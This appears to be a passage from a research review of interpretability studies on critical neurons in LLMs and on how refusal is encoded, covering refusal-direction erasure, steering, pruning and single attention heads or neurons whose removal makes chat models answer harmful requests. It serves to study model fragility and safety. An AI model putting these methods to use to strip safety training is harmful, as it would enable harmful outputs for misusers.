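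Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested whole neurons instead of single weights in 21 models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a short input text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed. They then zeroed neurons one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between three and 45 neurons, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to more than 22,000.

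Without its seven critical neurons, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored zero on all seven tests that Qin and colleagues gave it, including tests of knowledge, programming and following instructions. It answered a question about the capital of France with a row of backslashes. Two other models of about the same size also scored zero on all seven tests.

A model failed only when its critical neurons were removed together. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four such neurons. Its perplexity is normally about 18, and it stayed below 19 after the removal of any one of them and below 25 after the removal of any three. Removing all four raised it to almost 1.6 million. An experiment that removed neurons one at a time would not have identified any of the four as critical.

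Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct collapsed less dramatically. Qin and colleagues had to remove 45 neurons to raise its perplexity at least tenfold, from 7.4 to 101, and removing as many as 1,000 of the top-ranked neurons did not raise it a hundredfold. The effect also depends on how the neurons are ranked. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activity or by a gradient-based score raised perplexity only modestly.

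### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are highly active whatever the model is doing. They gave each model four prompts, testing general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a second language. In every block, they kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four prompts. They then zeroed a growing share of these, starting with the most active, until the model failed. They call the resulting set keystone neurons.

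They count any row or column of the attention and feed-forward matrices as a neuron, which gives about 1.2 million neurons in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Qin and colleagues' figures imply about 226 million for a Llama model of the same size. The tiny percentages of neurons removed in the two papers are therefore not comparable, and the absolute numbers are a better guide.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 keystone neurons, 0.0072% of its total. Removing them reduced its scores to zero on MMLU, Math500 (competition mathematics), a multilingual mathematics test and a programming test. Removing 90 random neurons hardly changed the four scores. Ji and colleagues then removed larger numbers of random neurons to see how many it took to make the model fail in the same way.

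| Neurons removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | Math500 | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| 1,408 random neurons | 70.5% | 47.8% | 12.0 |
| 14,272 random neurons | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19.0 |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

All four scores reached zero only after 1,600 times as many neurons were removed. Much earlier, removing about 14,000 random neurons had already cut the model's Math500 score by nearly three quarters.

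When Ji and colleagues replaced the activity of the keystone neurons with its average over a reply, the scores still fell to zero, so the model needs that activity to vary from token to token. They also tried removing the same number of neurons, chosen for having the largest weights. This lowered Llama's MMLU score only from 71.3% to 67.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 75.7% to 45.2%. Selecting neurons by weight therefore finds some important ones but misses the set whose removal causes total collapse.

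The set of keystone neurons depends little on the prompts. Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts and measured the overlap between pairs of the resulting sets. They defined overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For most models, the average overlap was between 80% and 95%, and the lowest was 74%.

### Perplexity and test scores can disagree

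A score of zero on MMLU is lower than guessing would give, which suggests that the damaged model no longer produced answers the scoring program could read. This could happen whether or not the model still had the knowledge. On one of their tests, for example, Qin and colleagues accept only answers in the exact form "The answer is (X)". If a model prints backslashes, it hardly matters whether it lost the knowledge or only the ability to give a readable answer, but some of Ji and colleagues' models seem to have been much less damaged.

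| Model | Keystone neurons | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, keystone neurons removed | Perplexity, random neurons removed | Math500, intact | Math500, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 11.8 | 522 | 11.8 | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 12.4 | 18,824 | 13.8 | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 94.2% | 63.8% |
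| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 126 | 33.3 | 20,981 | 189 | 84.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7,001 | 16.4 | 282 | 16.2 | 94.6% | 58.0% |

All five models scored zero on all four tests without their keystone neurons. Yet Qwen3-8B's perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. It could still predict ordinary text fairly well, so "complete collapse" is a poor description of what happened to its ability to model language. Llama's perplexity rose by a larger proportion when it lost 14,272 random neurons, and it still answered half of the MMLU questions correctly. The zero scores may be due to the tests' format, in which the model has to continue from its own words and one bad token can lead to more. When researchers measure perplexity, the model predicts each token of a finished text from the correct words before it.

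Zeroing super weights can also damage a model's text prediction much more than its score on a multiple-choice test. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights of OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to more than 42,000, but its ARC-Easy score fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They scored the test by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the four answers, and a model may still rank finished answers fairly well when it can no longer write a sentence.

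The table is also evidence against the claim that random removal is harmless. Removing 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B cut its Math500 score by almost a third, and random removal cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by more than a third. The scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell much less. The three models that lost the most are built to reason at length before answering, which may give small errors more chances to spoil the result. The randomly chosen neurons may also have happened to be unusually important.

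### Groups of neurons that work together

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging, to find groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The method treats the recorded activity as a mixture of separate signals and estimates each signal along with the neurons that carry it. The researchers applied it to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and called the resulting groups functional networks.

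In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they removed ten such networks, which together contain less than 2% of the neurons. For comparison, they removed a random 15% of the neurons.

| GPT-2's accuracy | Intact | Random 15% removed | Ten networks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
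| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The effect of removing a network did not depend on its size. On the news task, removing one network of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 57.5%, while removing another of 72 neurons left it at 84.7%. Separately removing two networks of 15 neurons each gave accuracies of 84.8% and 67.5%. The number of neurons removed therefore does not measure how much of a model's function is lost.

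Liu and colleagues also kept the networks and removed the other neurons. By splitting the activity into more networks, they found that 1,606 of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons were enough to sort the news articles as accurately as the intact model. Some of the remaining neurons may matter for other tasks.

The scores of two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B, fell to zero or near zero on most tasks after the models lost ten networks. Liu and colleagues tested these models differently from GPT-2, so the damage may only look worse. They had trained GPT-2 separately for each task, whereas the larger models had to write their answers in response to a prompt. On a question with two possible answers, a score of zero again suggests unreadable output more than lost knowledge.

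### What general collapse can't explain

These experiments show that some parts of a model matter far more than others, which is a weaker finding than that the model has hubs. Of the researchers who caused a collapse, only Zheng and colleagues had ranked the removed parts by their number of links. In the other experiments, a critical neuron could have few links, as some essential yeast proteins do.

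The collapse also has little to do with the later training that teaches a model to refuse. Qin and colleagues removed the same three neurons from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-72B and from the version trained as an assistant, and perplexity exploded in both. Removing seven neurons had the same effect in several 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with and without assistant training. In most of the model families that Ji and colleagues examined, the keystone neurons were largely in place after pretraining, but many of Gemma 3's changed in later training.

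Li and Subramani's measure of necessity subtracts the effect of a random removal. For the 90 keystone neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is 0.99 on MMLU, 0.98 on Math500, 0.97 on the multilingual test and 1.02 on the programming test, so these neurons are about equally necessary for all four. A test of refusal would probably give a similar number, but that would not show that they are refusal neurons.

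Ji and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label requests as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.8% when they updated only the weights of its keystone neurons, and to 75.7% when they updated all its weights. Training only the keystone neurons on mathematics also raised the model's Math500 score, from 49.6% to 51.2%, while training all the weights lowered it to 31.4%. The keystone neurons are therefore useful for training on both tasks, but this isn't evidence that either ability is stored in them.

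Subramanian and colleagues found the reverse for individual weights. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, including super weights, its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of random weights in the matrices that contain most of the super weights instead raised the score from 60.7% to 64.2%. So whether the parts a model cannot lose are good places to train a new behavior may depend on the parts and the method.

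A model that answers every request with backslashes neither refuses nor complies, so the loss of its critical neurons reveals nothing specific about refusal.

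## Refusal and the single direction

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. This direction is the line along which a model's average activity on harmful requests differs from its average activity on harmless ones. Without it, the models usually stopped refusing harmful requests, but they still wrote normally and answered exam questions, unlike models that lose their critical neurons.

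### What erasing and adding the direction did

The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

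On another set of 159 harmful requests, the result depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. The table gives harmful compliance rates.

| Model | Intact, with system prompt | Direction erased, with system prompt | Direction erased, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
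| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, Llama-2 70B still gave no usable harmful answer for more than 95% of the requests. Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, but the Llama-2 models evidently had another way to withhold harmful answers when the system prompt encouraged it. Unlike Qwen's, the Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though further tests suggested that this difference alone doesn't explain the gap.

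General ability hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K moved by at most 1.5 points, and some rose. Across all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score on these tests outside the range expected from chance. Scores did fall consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the five largest models. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Compared with the earlier removal experiments, this removal was very selective.

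### Comparison with random directions

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compared a refusal direction with random ones in models that accept spoken requests. They used a logarithmic scale to score how strongly the first token of a reply favored a refusal ("I'm sorry") over an answer ("Sure"). A positive score means refusal is more likely. In Qwen2.5-Omni, erasing the refusal direction at one middle layer lowered the average score from 6.85 to −0.25, while erasing a random direction changed the average by at most 0.02.

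A random direction is a weak control, however, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. Foo and Lee therefore also erased directions that separate one set of harmless requests from another. This changed the score by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 in the most extreme of eight cases. Erasing the refusal direction had about 15 times the average effect of this stricter control, compared with more than 350 times the effect of erasing random directions.

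A change in the first token doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In four audio models, erasing the direction at one layer lowered the score by similar amounts, 5.6 to 7.7 points. It turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher scores, about 13 and 8, so they probably still leaned towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer, so the DeSTA result doesn't contradict theirs.

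### In what sense is a direction a hub?

A direction is part of the residual stream that connects attention heads and neurons, rather than a node in the network. Some components write along it and later ones read from it. Erasing it therefore differs from removing a hub, which cuts every connection through that node. The components stay connected and can still pass on any information that the erased direction didn't carry.

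All directions have the same degree if we count only the wiring, because any part can write along any of them. A useful count would have to cover the parts that write a sizeable amount along the refusal direction and the later parts whose output changes when it is removed. The same counts for many other directions would be needed to show whether this one stands out. As with Kendiukhov's cell model, the result would depend on the minimum effect size chosen for inclusion.

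Arditi and colleagues measured how much each attention head in Qwen 1.8B writes to the direction, but studied only the top eight further. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) give a partial count of the readers in *What Drives Representation Steering?* They added a refusal vector to the stream of three small models and estimated how much each later link contributed to the change in the reply. They then looked for a small set of links that could reproduce 85% of the effect, and needed about 900 of 8,790 links in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B, or between 8% and 11%.

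Some of these links run directly from the added vector to a part that takes it as input. Cheng and colleagues' percentages imply about 71 such links in Gemma, 378 in Llama and 483 in Qwen, out of a possible 188, 657 and 785. The vector therefore acts through 38% to 62% of its possible direct links. That share is high, but these links are likely to matter more than most because the vector enters the model at this point. Cheng and colleagues treated each feed-forward block as a single node and did not make the same count for vectors unrelated to refusal. Their figures therefore give only a partial measure of the vector's degree, with no average to compare it to.

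They also found that quite different refusal vectors use mostly the same links. They obtained three vectors by different methods and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the sets of links overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each vector still worked when restricted to the links found for another. If refusal has a hub, it may be the group of parts that read these vectors rather than any single direction in the stream.

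A vector can also suppress refusal when subtracted but barely provoke it when added. In Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues kept only nine of a refusal vector's 3,072 coordinates. When they subtracted this reduced vector, the model gave unsafe answers to 83% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the full vector. But when they added it, the model still answered 96% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the full vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a similarly reduced vector lost most of both effects.

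### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that there is only one refusal direction. They searched for sets of directions in which every member stops refusals when erased and provokes them when added. These sets form cones. If b₁ and b₂ are two directions at right angles, the cone between them contains every mixture

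λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or more and not both zero

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five such edges in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In cones with more edges, more of the directions worked poorly, and this decline began at fewer edges in smaller models.

The evidence suggests that the extra directions in a cone are extra points of failure rather than backups, since erasing any one direction is enough to stop many refusals. If b₂ could sustain refusal without b₁, erasing b₁ would leave refusals intact.

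Directions at right angles can also belong to one mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing either the original kind of refusal direction or a second one at right angles to it reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which erasing one direction must not change the other's strength at any layer.

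They still found several directions that came close to this standard and were also independent of the original direction. Each new direction stopped fewer refusals than the last, but clearly more than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than erasing the original direction, but erasing several directions of the original kind, taken from different layers, did not. This is the best evidence against a single direction, because if the original direction accounted for all refusal, directions independent of it should have little effect.

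The independence may be partly an artifact of the search. Wollschläger and colleagues used the original direction to generate the model replies that the new directions had to reproduce. They acknowledge that using the same replies for every direction may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

Their results refute the claim that refusal depends on only one direction. But their experiments again found that erasing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, which is the claim that matters for fragility. The search also found single directions that do less collateral damage when erased. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing the original direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while erasing the new one lowered it only to 51.4. Nearly half of the original loss therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction, not from the loss of refusal.

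### Secondary directions that shape the main one

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and compared its internal activity before and after. With one of their two training methods, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers. The change involved more directions in later layers, with the most around layer 20.

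In the later layers, the largest of these directions predicted well whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to particular features of a prompt, such as role-playing or a hypothetical story. Pan and colleagues traced how these signals from earlier layers feed the main direction in later ones. In one example, a direction that responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" weakened the signal to refuse, contributing −0.11 to the main direction, while the largest direction at the same layer contributed 0.52.

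This refines the single-direction account. Many signals affect the decision, but much of their influence passes through one dominant direction, which roughly resembles a hub with many incoming links. However, the method detects only what the extra training changed, so it would miss any part of refusal that the model already had. Models can refuse many harmful requests before any safety training.

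### Measuring from a different zero

Erasure sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that zero is the wrong target, because this component may be far from zero when the model answers a request. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the component's typical value when the model does not refuse.

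In the earlier two-number example, h = (3, 1) had a reading of 2.6 along r = (0.6, 0.8), and erasure turned h into (1.44, −1.08). Suppose the average reading on answered requests is 1.5. The affine version then adds 1.5 along r after erasure, which gives (1.44, −1.08) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.34, 0.12), with a reading of 1.5. Mean ablation differs from zeroing in the same way.

In one of the ten models Marshall and colleagues tested, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain erasure produced strings of random characters, while the affine version produced coherent text and no refusal. The affine version keeps the single direction and changes only the point from which it is measured. Nonsense after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a direction is vital to everything the model does, since the cause may be the choice of zero point.

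### Is it a direction for refusal or for harm?

Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their comparison can't distinguish these, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Separating harm from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

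Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. They found that the refusal direction mostly reflects surface signals of refusal rather than the model's assessment of harm, according to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026). If so, a model that loses the direction may still recognize a request as harmful while answering it. This changes the interpretation of the direction but not the effect of erasing it.

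The separation may be hard to see in practice. Rodríguez and colleagues computed one direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and another by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Where they could estimate both, the two directions were closely aligned, with a similarity of 76% to 97% of the maximum that estimation noise allowed. Erasing one would therefore remove much of the other.

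The wording of the requests can also affect the direction. Foo and Lee's harmful requests were phrased naturally, while their harmless ones came from templates. When they recomputed the direction with naturally phrased harmless requests, the effect of erasing it shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, which is no larger than the most extreme of their eight comparisons between harmless sets. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from differences in phrasing.

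### Refusing to act and refusing to talk

The direction can also differ between settings. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful tasks in conversation and with software tools for carrying them out. In an intermediate condition, the model could see the tools but was told to reply in ordinary prose. The table shows refusal rates and, in the last column, the cosine similarity between the directions for harm in conversation and in tool use.

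| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to use the tools | Similarity of harm directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 0.26 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 0.25 |
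| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 0.71 |

Every model refused less often when it could act, and just showing it the tools caused a large part of the drop. Rodríguez and colleagues scored the two settings differently, checking for harmful tool calls in one and using a judge model in the other, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 10%.

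The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when they had tools. The direction found in conversation separated the two kinds of request fairly well in tool use, and the direction found in tool use did the same in conversation. But at the same reading along the harm direction, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools, especially if the reading was low. The similarity between the two directions did not determine how much refusal fell. It was 0.22 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, but one lost 84 points and the other 27.

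Rodríguez and colleagues also erased refusal directions in graded doses. A dose of λ subtracts λ(h·r)r from the stream, so a dose of 1 erases the direction completely and a higher dose overshoots. For requests that a model had refused both in conversation and in tool use, the tool-use refusals broke at lower doses. They call this only suggestive, because the erased direction may fit one setting better than the other, but a search for disruptive prompts, which doesn't rely on any direction, gave the same ordering. Testing only in conversation may therefore overestimate how much damage a model's refusals can withstand.

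### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes part of their input. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Reasoning available to the model | Steered while answering | Harmful requests answered |
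|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning protected refusal, since steering worked much better without it. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the written reasoning, which the model reads again as it composes the answer, and not only on a direction in the residual stream. Reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect, leading to harmful answers even after the steering had stopped (last row).

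Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes such models more resistant to changes in internal activity alone, but this holds only if the reasoning stays fixed. When steering also affected the reasoning, the model answered 94% of the requests, about as many as models without reasoning do. The experiment tested only steering, on one model, so it doesn't establish what erasing the direction would do.

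### Refusals that turn into deflections

Models refuse for reasons other than harm. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared how Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests and questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each category, they found the SAE features that set it apart from ordinary questions and removed the top 250. Removing the features for harm reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the features for questions about the model reduced those refusals to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Removing random features changed neither rate.

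The two kinds of refusal therefore depend at least partly on different features. The exact percentages are uncertain because each category had at most 20 prompts, but the difference is large. This counts against a single direction controlling every refusal, though Arditi and colleagues made that claim only about harmful requests.

Directions can also affect how a model words its refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harm while the model answered questions about itself, the model kept refusing but changed its wording. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when a random direction of the same strength was added. Khindkar and Povarova also describe a related result by Joad and colleagues (2026), who computed directions for eleven categories of refusal. Steering along each direction produced refusals about equally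 well, and the refusals differed mainly in phrasing.

The drop to 35% in refusals of questions about the model overstates how much the model revealed, because the figure comes from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. A judge model classified 65% of the original replies as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining it. After the removal, 40% were formal refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither. The average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by 0.20, too little to distinguish from no change.

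## Refusal in single neurons and attention heads

Any part of a model can write along the refusal direction, so the direction alone does not show which neurons and attention heads the model needs in order to refuse. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat for parts that the models need for refusing and for little else.

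### Separating safety from usefulness

Wei and colleagues scored every weight on how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. When they removed the weights that scored highest for refusal from the 7B model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two possible answers and three offer four. The weights that mattered most for refusal evidently mattered for reading and reasoning too.

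Wei and colleagues then removed only weights that ranked high for safety and lower for usefulness. Deleting 2.4% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from zero to 92%, and lowered accuracy to 0.51. That drop in accuracy, which they describe as a mild loss of usefulness, is a third of the distance between the intact model's score and guessing.

Removing directions was more selective. Any weight matrix is a sum of simpler matrices that each write along one direction, and Wei and colleagues removed at most six of the 4,096 directions from each matrix. The model then failed to refuse 71% of the requests, while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. Both percentages count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so they don't show how many replies were usable harmful answers.

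A smaller removal can leave a model looking safe when it isn't. Wei and colleagues tested strings of text that are appended to a request to get past refusal, and these never worked on the intact 13B model. After they removed 0.53% of its weights, the model still refused 87% of plain harmful requests, but appending the strings worked on 84% of them. Eckhoff and Mörters proved something similar for networks, which can stay connected after losing their oldest nodes but become vulnerable to random loss.

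Freezing the weights that matter most for safety did not preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues froze up to 48% of the 7B model's weights, starting with those safety weights, and trained the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. The model then failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, the same share as with nothing frozen.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) copied the activity of about 20,000 feed-forward neurons from models with extra safety training into versions without that training, and recovered over 90% of the safety performance. Copying random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer did not have this effect. But 20,000 neurons are 3% to 6% of those in the models, which is a lot for a set of hubs.

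### One attention head in Llama-2

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that disabling a much smaller part of a model can weaken refusal. Disabling one of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 attention heads raised the harmful compliance rate from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b, which comes from the same pretrained model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Zhou and colleagues chose the head separately for each request, but disabling the same head for every request raised the rate about as much in Llama-2. Disabling any one of most of the other heads had little effect.

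The result depends on how the head is disabled. Zhou and colleagues made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it passed on an average of the text instead of the information it normally picks out. They also tried shrinking the output of heads to almost nothing. Using this second method on up to five heads, chosen for the method and kept the same for every request, raised harmful compliance by at most 0.03. This suggests that the damage came from the averaged signal rather than from the loss of the head, although the two methods also selected mostly different heads.

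Other experiments that zeroed heads also had little effect. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that zeroing up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in Mistral, Llama 3 or Gemma, each of which had refused between 39 and 50 requests. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), zeroing each of the 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn never lowered the refusal rate. Removing attention more broadly did lower it, but the replies were gibberish.

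One reason may be that information about harm is available in many places. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each head in Llama-2-7B-chat, and for about half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that removing selected harm-detecting heads sharply weakened refusal in six models, far more than removing random heads did. Still, these heads carried only part of the signal. Replacing their output on harmful prompts with their output on neutral ones moved the signal in later refusal heads at most 35% of the way to its neutral level, and less than 1% in Llama 3. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also finds refusal concentrated in a few heads and proposes training to spread it out.

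### How perturbation probing scores a neuron

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu and colleagues searched the feed-forward neurons instead. Like Foo and Lee, they measured how strongly a model's first token favors refusing over answering. They subtracted the model's average score for tokens such as "Sure" from its average score for tokens such as "Sorry". The sign of this refusal gap matched what the model went on to do for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families.

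They ranked each neuron by the size of

score = coupling × response

The coupling is how much one unit of the neuron's activity adds to the gap, which the researchers calculated from the model's weights. The response is how much the neuron's activity changes when they alter the prompt slightly so that the model recognizes the prompt's harmful words less well. Suppose a neuron has a coupling of 0.5 and its activity falls by 2. Its score is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so it lowers the gap by about 1. If another neuron's activity falls ten times as much, by 20, but its coupling is only 0.02, it lowers the gap by just 0.4.

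Liu and colleagues selected the 50 top-ranked neurons of the 350,208 in Qwen3-4B. Of these, 22 promote refusal words and 28 suppress compliant words. Zeroing all 50 shrank the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons' activity from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

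The exact number of neurons needed is less clear. On the 200 new prompts, removing ten neurons shrank the gap by only 2%, and removing 20 shrank it by 40%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 56% drop from removing ten neurons in the same model. Different prompts may explain the discrepancy.

### Losing the template

Removing these 50 neurons changed the form of 80% of 520 replies but made only three harmful. Most often, in 296 cases, the model gave a warning instead of a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request." Asked for a hacking tutorial, for example, it replied that hacking is "illegal and unethical" and described the legal consequences. Another 96 replies became unclear. The three harmful replies all included disclaimers.

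A program that counts refusal phrases would record the warning about hacking as a successful attack. If it treated all 296 warnings and 96 unclear replies this way, it would report a harmful compliance rate of 76% instead of 0.6%. Liu and colleagues' paper also shows how much the measure matters. In a separate test with short replies and a looser standard, they removed the same number of neurons from the same model and counted 12 of 14 refusals as flipping to compliance.

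However, the figure of three may be too low. Some of the unclear replies began an article or story on the harmful subject before changing course, and Liu and colleagues consider these more worrying than the warnings.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) zeroed 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons in eight Llama and Qwen chat models and found a similar difference between measures.

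| Models | Average fall in refusals, counted by phrases | Average rise in harmfulness, scored by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Four Llama models | 54 points | 6% |
| Four Qwen models | 67 points | 31% |

The phrase counts are also unstable. Herring and colleagues report that the intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of harmful requests in one test and 43% in another. They attribute the difference to the examples they used to find the neurons, but that choice can't affect an unmodified model.

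Liu and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-4B has a thin refusal template on top of much more robust safety, because its warnings survived the removal of 500 neurons. This shows only that the warnings are robust to that kind of removal. Yu and colleagues got a pretrained Llama-3-8B to answer most harmful requests by removing nearly 8,000 neurons by their way of counting, about 150 times as many as Liu and colleagues removed to break the template. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, ended most refusals in seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models by altering one neuron. They forced the neuron to a new value instead of deleting it, so the experiment resembles steering more than hub removal. A judge model rated most of the replies as coherent and not refusals, and a safety classifier flagged most of them as unsafe.

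A model may also have several small sets of neurons that can each control refusal. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same version of Llama-3-8B, the sets they found overlapped by only 26% on average, although each could produce refusals without the other feed-forward neurons. Dormant refusal features may give the model other ways to refuse.

Refusal neurons also differ by subject. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prompts about suicide, about two thirds of the top 50 neurons were the same as in the general search, but the top neuron for general refusal was not in the top 500. After they removed the general refusal neurons, replies to seven of 17 suicide-related prompts changed from unclear to a firm refusal.

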